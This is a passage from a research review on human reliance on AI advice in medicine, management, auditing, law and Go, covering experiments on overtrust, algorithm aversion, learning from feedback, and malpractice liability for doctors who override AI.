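The trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence from ordinary care. It looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, which suggests that wholesale copying was uncommon. But this comparison doesn't measure how physicians responded when the chatbot was wrong, and averaging across notes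 could hide rare cases of overreliance.

Resisting AI outputs can also make decisions worse. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested professional radiologists with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not uniformly improve their diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. Unlike the experiments that planted wrong advice, this one used an actual system, so it could reveal cases where radiologists wrongly discounted correct outputs.

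Medical Economics reports that in roughly three quarters of studies on the subject, people distrusted and overrode algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms were more accurate, and that this tendency was strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. If so, a claim of superhuman performance might do too little to change a doctor's mind. But a doctor who prefers human judgment may still accept a particular output, as the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study showed. Members of the same profession, and even the same doctor on different cases, can wrongly reject some outputs and wrongly accept others.

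### Managers, auditors, lawyers and players

A large experiment outside medicine varied how managers thought of an AI system, but not how good they thought it was. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave 813 managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. They read that the documents came from an AI tool, from an "AI employee" named ALEX-3, or from a human employee named Alex. The documents were the same whichever source was named.

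On average, the descriptions made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Wiles and colleagues scored each manager's review from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors the manager caught with the share of flagged passages that were actually wrong. The average score was 0.48 when the AI was described as a tool, and describing it as an employee changed the average by less than 0.01.

In the initial survey, 23% of managers reported that their companies already list AI agents on their organisational charts. The results were different among managers at such companies. Their review score fell 16%, from 0.44 with the AI tool to about 0.37 with the AI employee. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

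However, many of these managers contested ALEX-3's work by asking for an additional review. Half of those in the AI tool group did so, and the AI employee description raised this share by 22 percentage points. Managers gained money from a request if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them, so the extra requests may partly have been a sensible response to doing a worse review.

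The subgroup result needs to be tested in a second experiment. If the subgroup made up the same share of the final sample, it contained only about 190 managers, roughly 60 for each description. Bedard (*AI Framing and Review Behavior*, 2026) registered the experiment in advance, but the public entry doesn't list a comparison by organisational chart, and the full analysis plan is not public.

The descriptions differed in length of service as well as in the word "employee". ALEX-3 had been on the manager's team for six months, while the manager had only recently started using the AI tool. Some managers may have taken the longer service as a sign that ALEX-3 had proved itself. The six months would then act as a weak claim about performance, which could explain part of the effect without any change in how managers thought about responsibility.

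Publicity made the finding seem broader than it was. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 people caught 18% fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee. It does not mention that there was no overall effect or that the result was limited to a subgroup. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a public account from MIT, does report that the differences across all managers were not significant.

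Auditors may discount AI advice. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. This looks like underreliance, but the experiment did not test how auditors respond to a claim that the system is better than specialists.

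For lawyers, much of the evidence comes from court filings that contain false citations or unchecked legal propositions. These filings can't show whether marketing led the lawyers to miss the errors, and they leave out every lawyer who caught such errors before filing.

Professional Go players have lived with a true claim of superhuman AI performance for about a decade. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) found that professionals played better moves after superhuman Go programs appeared. However, the study judged the moves with a Go program, so copying the program's mistakes would count as improvement. This method can't show whether players trust the program too much in the rare positions where it fails, such as those with a large, half-surrounded ring of stones.

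### Does expertise protect professionals?

Experts seem to accept less advice than novices do, but it is less clear that they are better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Of the 11 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review on how expertise affects clinicians' decisions, four found that experts agreed with AI less than novices did, and seven found no clear relationship. Two studies, including the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

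In that experiment, about 42% of the internal and emergency medicine doctors gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, compared with 28% of the radiologists. Overall, the radiologists resisted wrong advice about half the time, and the other doctors about 38% of the time. Radiologists are better at reading chest X-rays, so part of this difference would probably exist without the advice.

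The mammography results in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment are harder to explain in this way. The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Experience seems to have helped them notice or trust their own disagreement with the system. But the groups could also have differed in skill, with correct suggestions raising the weaker readers to the level of the stronger ones. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

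*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded 499 cases in which a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI system's. It shows how often clinicians switched and whether they were right when they didn't.

| Clinicians | Disagreements | Accepted the system's diagnosis | Right when they rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors of otology | 76 | 66% | 42% |
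| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | 47% |
| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | 17% |

The professors rejected the system's diagnosis more often than either group of residents, but they were no better than the senior residents at choosing when to reject it. The professors and senior residents both chose much better than the junior residents, who were right in only 8 of 48 rejections.

Accepting the system's diagnosis was usually the better choice for all the clinicians in this study. When they switched to it, they were right 96% of the time. The professors' greater independence therefore probably made them miss some correct diagnoses, though it would have helped them with a less reliable system.

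*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a general pattern in earlier research in which experts discount even superior recommendations and novices follow even poor ones. This rule is too simple for medicine. The intensive-care experiment found no correlation between clinical experience and the influence of AI suggestions. Radiologists with decades of practice can also be new to AI, and 71% of those in the video study had never used an AI or computer-aided detection tool.

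A claim of superhuman performance could affect experts and novices differently. A junior resident who hears that a system beats specialists has good reason to believe it also beats her, and she may stop looking for its mistakes. A professor can more easily assume that the specialists in the test were worse than she is. An experiment could test this by showing both groups the same claim and the same planted errors, with enough participants to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

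## Does experience with a system correct a mistaken first impression?

Experience can correct a mistaken first impression of a system, but only if its errors are visible, common enough to notice and clearly the system's fault. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) point out that people accept advice more readily from automation they judge to be reliable. A radiologist who overrates a system at first should therefore defer to it less as she sees it fail. But she may never see it fail, or she may blame its errors on a difficult image or on herself.

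Many professionals find out late or never how their decisions turned out. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home often doesn't hear what happened next, and a lawyer who settles a case doesn't find out whether a judge would have accepted her argument. In breast screening, follow-up tests usually reveal a false alarm within weeks, but a missed cancer may not surface for years. Experience may therefore correct a radiologist's trust in the system when it flags a scan, but barely change her trust when it clears one.

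### How many cases it takes to tell 95% from 85%

Suppose a seller says a system is 95% accurate, but it is only 85% accurate where it is used. Suppose also that a radiologist there is right 90% of the time, and her errors are independent of the system's. If the seller's figure were correct, she should defer to the system when they disagree, because it would be right in 68% of those cases, but at 85% accuracy it would be right in only 39% of them, and she should not.

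Bayes' rule shows how quickly a professional could tell whether a system is 85% or 95% accurate if she learned the right answer to every case. An error is three times as likely if the system is 85% accurate (15% against 5%), so each error triples the odds that it is. Each correct output multiplies those odds by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895, so it takes about ten correct outputs to cancel out one error.

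If she starts with even odds between 85% and 95% accuracy, and the system really is 85% accurate, she would typically need about 42 cases to become 95% certain of that. If she believed the seller at first, and put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of 95% accuracy, she would typically need about 73.

Luck can delay this, since an 85% system has a one-in-five chance of getting its first ten cases right. A trial of fixed length needs 93 cases to mislead her no more than 5% of the time, whether the system is 95% or 85% accurate. She should conclude that it is 85% accurate if it gets nine or more wrong. If she learns the outcome of only one case in five, she will need 465 cases. Judging how many cancers a system misses takes far longer, because she needs 93 women with cancer to tell a system that catches 95% of cancers from one that catches 85%. If one woman in a hundred has cancer, that means 9,300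 mammograms.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 105 and 118 participants recruited on Prolific who said they worked as doctors. Each participant imagined treating 60 patients who had a fictitious disease with a drug still in development. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

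The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Drug effective (105 physicians) | Drug useless (118 physicians) |
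|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. On average, about seven of those patients stayed ill but would have recovered with the drug, compared with fewer than two of the "highly sensitive" patients.

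The physicians' decisions also made the labels look right. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. To detect the error, a physician had to compare recovery among only the patients she had treated, roughly 27 in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, a difference of 14 percentage points could easily arise by chance, so one physician could not have ruled out that the labels were informative. But chance differences would have favoured each group equally often, so they can't explain the 18-point difference in average ratings.

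In the second experiment, treatment had no effect on recovery, which removed this complication, and the ratings still differed by 20 points. Physicians also believed that the drug worked. That mistake may have little to do with AI, because people tend to credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway.

Physicians in the first experiment rated the reliability of the classification after seeing all 60 patients, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how strongly they followed the labels.

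Vinas and colleagues note that they did not tell participants whether anyone had validated the system. They think the physicians would have taken the outcomes more seriously if the system had been labeled "experimental". Neither experiment tested this, so they show that physicians followed wrong outputs but not how a claim about the system affected them. They also don't show that an AI label has a special effect, since an earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among anonymous internet users without describing the classification as AI-based.

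The physicians knew nothing about the disease except what they saw on the screen, so it was reasonable to follow the labels at first. Doctors are trained to follow established classifications, and in practice they would also have a patient's history. The physicians' ratings of the drug's effectiveness are harder to defend this way, because they had just seen the patients' outcomes.

### Learning when every answer gets a grade

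People can learn quickly if a system is often wrong and they find out immediately. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, ran an online experiment with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants briefly saw a cloud of coloured dots, then an AI system's verdict on which colour was most common and its stated confidence. They judged whether the system was right and were immediately told if it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

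The system was right half the time for every group, but the confidence figures it showed were too high for one group and too low for another. A third group saw reversed figures, so high confidence meant the system was probably wrong. A fourth group saw figures without these distortions.

With the overconfident system, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. They accepted 62% of its wrong verdicts at first and 19% by the end. People with the underconfident system improved about as much. Reversed confidence was harder to learn. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never got much better than guessing, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

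Li and Steyvers describe this learning with two numbers for each person. If the system reports confidence *c*, the person's estimate *v* of its chance of being right is given by

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is her general trust in the system, and *w* is the weight she gives to its stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how much the result surprised her. In the overconfident group, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, so when the system reported 50% confidence, participants gave it about a 65% chance of being right at the start and about 13% at the end. In the reversed group, those who learned the pattern ended with a clearly negative *w*. The others ended with a *w* near zero, so they had stopped believing the confidence figure but had not learned to do the opposite of what it suggested.

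This is good evidence that people can correct a false impression, but the conditions were unusually favourable. A system that is wrong half the time makes about 25 errors in 50 rounds, whereas a 95% accurate system would make two or three. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or absent, but they did not test this. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants with an overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident. Participants with the overconfident system also adopted its predictions more often than those with a well-calibrated system (70% compared with 57%).

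### Does success at one task raise trust in another?

A superhuman result usually comes from one narrow task, so it matters whether the trust it creates carries over to other work. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated assistant for three tasks. It was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order. In each round they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

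People whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry their beliefs from task to task. But part of this link probably reflects differences between people, because someone who is optimistic about AI will give high estimates throughout. When the researchers compared each participant only with herself, the carryover shrank to 0.4 points and was not statistically significant. But this comparison probably understates the carryover, because each person moved between tasks only twice.

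The random order of the tasks allows a better test. When the assistant had been ten points more accurate in the previous task, people's opening estimate for the next one was about 0.9 points higher. Their estimate would therefore be about five points higher after the 90% task than after the 30% task. This carryover seems real but small. It isn't clearly a mistake, since an assistant's success at one task is some reason to expect success at another, although Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard. All of these participants had watched the assistant work, so the experiment can't show how much trust carries over when a doctor has only read about a success.

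Within each task, people learned in the right direction but slowly. Before starting, they stated what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. The researchers used these statements to calculate how far each person's estimate should move in later rounds. The estimates actually moved about half that far. If a radiologist gave each outcome half its proper weight, she would typically need about 84 cases instead of 42 to tell a system that is 95% accurate from one that is 85% accurate.

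A system with superhuman results on hard cases may still fail on cases that people find easy, and such failures could damage its reputation more than other errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults, who watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

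The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones (23 cents compared with 25), but they did slightly lower people's general opinion of how useful AI is. Earlier studies that Anthis and colleagues cite found that people judge a system less accurate after it fails on easy tasks, so the effect of such errors is still uncertain.

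The bids also changed less than the error rates warranted. If the tool kept performing as it had in the demonstration, using it was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, but bids fell by only six cents rather than 20. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which may explain the low bids after one error but doesn't easily explain why five errors made so little difference.

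Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors as long as the pattern is clear. The pattern was clear in their experiment because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty and the errors came close together. A radiologist would find it much harder to notice errors that occur only with images from one scanner.

### When people abandon a better algorithm

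Seeing errors can also make people trust a system too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people used real data to forecast outcomes, such as how well business students had done after admission. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes more accurately. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. Four of the studies varied what people saw before choosing: the model's earlier results, the human's, both or neither.

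In all four, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it would have earned them more. This included people who had also seen the human's results, most of whom had watched the model do better than the human.

In the first study, with 361 people, a forecast earned money if it came within five percentiles of a student's true position. Participants estimated how often the model's forecasts and their own would be that accurate. The actual rates can be calculated from the bonuses that the two sets of forecasts would have earned.

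| What participants had seen | Expected success of the model | Expected success of their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual success* | *18%* | *14%* |

People who saw only the model's results rated it more accurately, though still too highly. But they still overestimated themselves, so they now rated themselves above the model. Correcting only one of the two mistakes led them to a worse choice. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw both the model's results and their own still rated the model slightly above themselves, and they too were less likely to choose it.

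High expectations may make the loss of trust worse. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect a machine to be flawless and so give its errors too much weight. In another of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 American states exactly right by number of airline passengers, but it ranked only six correctly. A claim of superhuman performance could encourage such expectations and then backfire when the system makes an ordinary mistake. Professionals may be especially prone to this, since *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research in which experts were often more averse to algorithms than other people. But Dietvorst and colleagues told participants only that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model, so their studies don't test the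 effect of claiming superhuman performance.

### Why trust persists in some cases and collapses in others

The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments kept following a useless classification, while many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants abandoned a useful model. One likely reason is that the model's errors were easier to see. Its forecasts of student success were off by an average of 23 percentiles, and participants saw the size of each error. The physicians never saw an unmistakable error, because a "highly sensitive" patient who stayed ill might have been unlucky. They could discover the problem only by comparing recovery rates across dozens of patients.

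The studies also differed in what participants could rely on instead of the system. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had their own forecasts, in which they were too confident, while the physicians had no knowledge of the disease to check the label against. An early run of correct outputs, like the one that opened Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, may also build trust that later errors reduce only slowly.

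The form of the feedback probably matters too. In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment, people saw total scores for themselves and the model instead of a series of individual misses, and afterwards they followed the model more.

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had to choose the model or the human for every forecast that counted. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Doctors and lawyers can usually change an output, so they may be less likely to give up on a system altogether.

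The same system can produce both reactions. A lawyer who finds an invented citation has caught an obvious error that is clearly the system's fault, and she can go back to doing her own research, so she may stop using a tool that would have helped her on most questions. But if the tool cites a real case and misstates what the court decided, and she doesn't read the case, she has no reason to trust the tool less.

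## Does disagreeing with AI expose a professional to blame?

Mock jurors are more likely to blame a doctor for missing a disease if an AI system caught it. A radiologist may therefore accept an output she doubts, because overriding it and being wrong would look worse than making the same mistake without AI. This pressure depends on how good other people think the system is, so a claim of superhuman performance could influence her even if she doesn't believe it. Most of the evidence comes from people who read short descriptions of invented lawsuits. It shows how they assign blame, but not how real trials end or whether doctors change their decisions. Lawyers, by contrast, face strong pressure to question AI outputs, because courts punish them for filing false AI-generated citations without checking them.

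### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues published the main experiment in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist whose patient had sued. Of these adults, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and the other 682 read about one who had missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions. One condition didn't mention AI. In two others, an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and in the remaining two, the system had caught it. One condition in each pair also gave the system's error rate.

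When participants heard no error rate, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case if the AI had caught the bleed, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. In the cancer case, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that just over 56% sided with the patient in the bleed case when there was no AI. Compared with having no AI, the radiologist fared about 17 points worse when the AI disagreed with her and barely better when it agreed, since a six-point difference could easily be chance with about 130 people in each group.

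These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the penalty should matter to a radiologist who thinks only about lawsuits. Suppose a system flags a scan that looks normal to her, and she puts the chance of a bleed at *p*. Assume that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit, that a jury blames her with probability *q*, and that losing would cost her *L*. Clearing the scan then has an expected legal cost of *pqL*. She orders another test when this exceeds the cost of the test, *c*, so her threshold is *p* = *c*/(*qL*). If *q* rises from 56% to 73%, the threshold falls by about a quarter. A radiologist who would otherwise clear patients with less than a 4% chance of a bleed would now clear only those below about 3%.

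On these assumptions, the AI penalty is fairly small because jurors were already quite willing to blame a radiologist who had no AI. It could be larger in practice if an AI flag also makes patients more likely to sue. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer could see what the radiologist overrode.

### What jurors know about the system's errors

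Participants blamed the radiologist less when they knew the system's error rate. In one condition, they read that the AI had caught the abnormality and that half its flags were false alarms (a false discovery rate of 50%). Bernstein believes that many people think of AI as "magic" and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. The experiment didn't measure what participants believed about AI, but this explanation fits the result.

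That explanation fits the other error rate less well. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, some participants read that its false omission rate was only 1%, meaning that 99 of every 100 all-clears were right. For the brain bleed, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. A 1% error rate makes a system look very good, so it gave these participants little reason to think AI is unreliable. They may have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if such a good system missed it. If so, evidence of the system's accuracy protected the radiologist who agreed with it from blame.

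If so, a superhuman claim might reduce blame for doctors who follow the system when it is wrong and increase blame for those who override it when it is right. The experiment directly supports only the first effect. Participants were not told that the system's flags were nearly always right, which a patient's lawyer would want a jury to hear. Disclosing an error rate might therefore hurt the defense of a radiologist who overrode a system with very few false alarms.

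It also isn't obvious that a 50% false discovery rate should excuse her. Many normal scans contain no hint of a bleed, so a flag that is right half the time is strong evidence. A radiologist with good reasons for her own reading might still clear the scan, but she should first look closely at the area the system marked.

### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026 the same team reported in *Nature Health* that how a radiologist uses AI also affects how much people blame her. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes an experiment in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can worsen bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

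In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, she read it first without AI and then again with the flag, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the figures give 41%.)

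The lower figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. Reading the scan alone first may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing, although the two experiments had different participants. Jurors may have given the second radiologist credit for looking twice or for forming her own opinion before seeing the flag. She did both, so the study can't separate these explanations.

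A second reading takes time, and in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes this as a trade-off that each practice has to settle for itself. The legally safest order of reading may also not be the most accurate. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians scored slightly higher when they saw the system's opinion before giving their own. A saved first reading could also count against a radiologist who spotted a bleed but changed her mind when the AI found none.

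### Following or rejecting advice about treatment

An earlier experiment tested blame for a doctor's choice of treatment rather than for missing a disease. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or five times as much. The doctor accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The main analysis included only the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks.

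In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American adults and added German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts instead of a lay jury. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, and a higher rating means less blame.

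| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' rating for the high dose with AI support as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale. Its other statistics imply that 6.07 is correct.)

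In 2020, the AI's support raised the doctor's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Participants rated a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give five times the usual dose as more reasonable than one who ignored that advice and gave the standard dose.

Three years later, the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points among American participants. The overall pattern was the same, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the benefit of agreeing with AI had shrunk by about two thirds. The later experiment used a different survey panel and a slightly different question, so the drop isn't good evidence that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

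The later results are more encouraging for a doctor who wants to reject unusual advice. When the AI recommended the high dose, American participants rated the doctor about equally whether she followed it or gave the standard dose. The German groups did not significantly penalise her for rejecting the advice either. The clearest penalty was for giving the high dose when the AI had recommended the standard one, a choice that went against both the AI and normal practice.

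Tobia and colleagues saw their findings as good news, because legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would stop doctors from using helpful AI. But if jurors excuse doctors for following AI, a doctor who correctly doubts a recommendation also has a legal reason to keep quiet. Neither experiment varied how well the AI was said to perform. In the first, participants read that the AI had all the relevant approvals, and in the second, they read about a tool that the hospital used routinely.

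These experiments also consider only cases where the patient has already been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's total legal risk depends on both the chance of harm and the chance that she will be held responsible for it. If overriding a recommendation halves the chance of harm, it reduces her risk even if jurors would be one and a half times as likely to blame her. A doctor with strong evidence that the system is wrong can therefore protect both her patient and herself by overriding it, so the legal pressure matters most when she has only a mild doubt.

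### Lawsuits are still rare

Participants in these studies read a short description and answered alone, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case together. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial, but jurors' attitudes can still matter in those cases because the likely verdict affects what each side will accept.

There have been few cases to compare with the experiments. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), Richard Anderson, head of The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, said he had seen almost no lawsuits related to AI. He also warned that a doctor takes a legal risk by following AI advice that departs from the current standard of care. Sánchez reports that the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

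The legal standard could change. Malpractice law generally compares a doctor with other competent doctors, so overriding AI is easier to defend while many other doctors don't use it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for ignoring a tool once it becomes highly accurate or standard in their field. Evidence that a system beats specialists would help a patient's lawyer make that argument. If the evidence came from a benchmark, the doctor's lawyer could reply that it didn't measure how reliable the system is where the doctor practices.

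### Do doctors change their decisions?

Doctors say they worry about being blamed for disagreeing with AI, but there is little evidence about what they do as a result. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in psychiatry, interviewees were wary of the legal risk of acting against AI recommendations. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, radiologists using a brain-bleed detector expressed similar discomfort, but they complained more about false alarms, which came up in 22 of 65 written comments.

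Doctors may also risk blame for agreeing with AI. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports that all ten physicians in its study were concerned that doctors might rely on AI without thinking, which could be negligent. One was also unsure how a written record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice would affect liability. In an opinion article that Sánchez cites, Sokol recommends that doctors keep such records and give a reason for their decision other than that the system produced the output. A good record could help a doctor defend a careful override, but a doctor who expects a lawyer to read it may prefer not to override the AI.

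Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Bernstein expects some of them to practise defensive medicine by ordering scans mainly to protect themselves. Cardiologists surveyed in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* said they would most often order more investigations when AI contradicted their judgement. But the survey didn't link this to fear of a lawsuit, and another test is often the best response to a serious disagreement.

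A doctor can also contest an AI's output by ordering an extra test. The test becomes unwarranted deference when she orders it only because of the AI's flag, and the system isn't reliable enough where she works to justify the cost and the patient's anxiety. None of these studies measured how often that happens. An experiment could measure it by giving doctors the same cases and AI outputs, and telling only some of them that the AI's findings would stay on the patient's record.

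### Lawyers who don't check

The best-known penalties for lawyers involving AI are for trusting it too much. American federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law behind any filing they sign. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had kept defending the citations after the other side couldn't find them.

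Such cases soon became common. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, held more than 500 court decisions about filings with AI-invented material. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, and not every court imposed a penalty, so the total doesn't show how many lawyers were sanctioned. Courts were still dealing with unchecked AI output in October 2026, when the filings based on a Westlaw tool came under review.

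Lawyers face a different pressure from radiologists, partly because citations are easy to check. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute, and nobody will blame her for leaving out one that doesn't exist. A radiologist can look at a scan again and still be wrong, and jurors who already know the patient had a bleed may find her second look unconvincing. The law therefore encourages lawyers to contest citations, whatever they have heard about the AI's performance.

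That protection is weaker for errors that take longer to check, such as a real case that the AI has misdescribed. Lawyers could also face blame for overriding AI, for example if a client loses money because of a contract clause that the software flagged and the lawyer dismissed. The client might argue, like the patient in Bernstein's experiment, that the lawyer ignored a correct warning. The mock-jury experiments covered only doctors, so they can't show how jurors would judge a lawyer.

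### The medical profession's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for American doctors, wants to move some of the liability to the companies that make and sell AI. Bruce (2026) reported in October, in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, that the AMA's framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that can make a buyer cover a vendor's losses.

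In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product harms a patient even though they used it as intended. It also wants developers to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The AMA argues that a hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors that result.

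Contracts can currently leave doctors with most of the responsibility. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death after screening with heart software, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The public may also blame doctors most. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a report on the mock-jury studies, cites Johns Hopkins researchers who say that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

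The proposed shield would mainly help doctors who made a mistake by following AI. It might not protect the radiologist in Bernstein's experiments, because the harm came from her decision to override a correct AI. If lawmakers protected only the first kind of doctor, they would widen the difference in legal risk between accepting an output and contesting it. A law could avoid this by also protecting doctors who check carefully before overriding a system and record their reasons.

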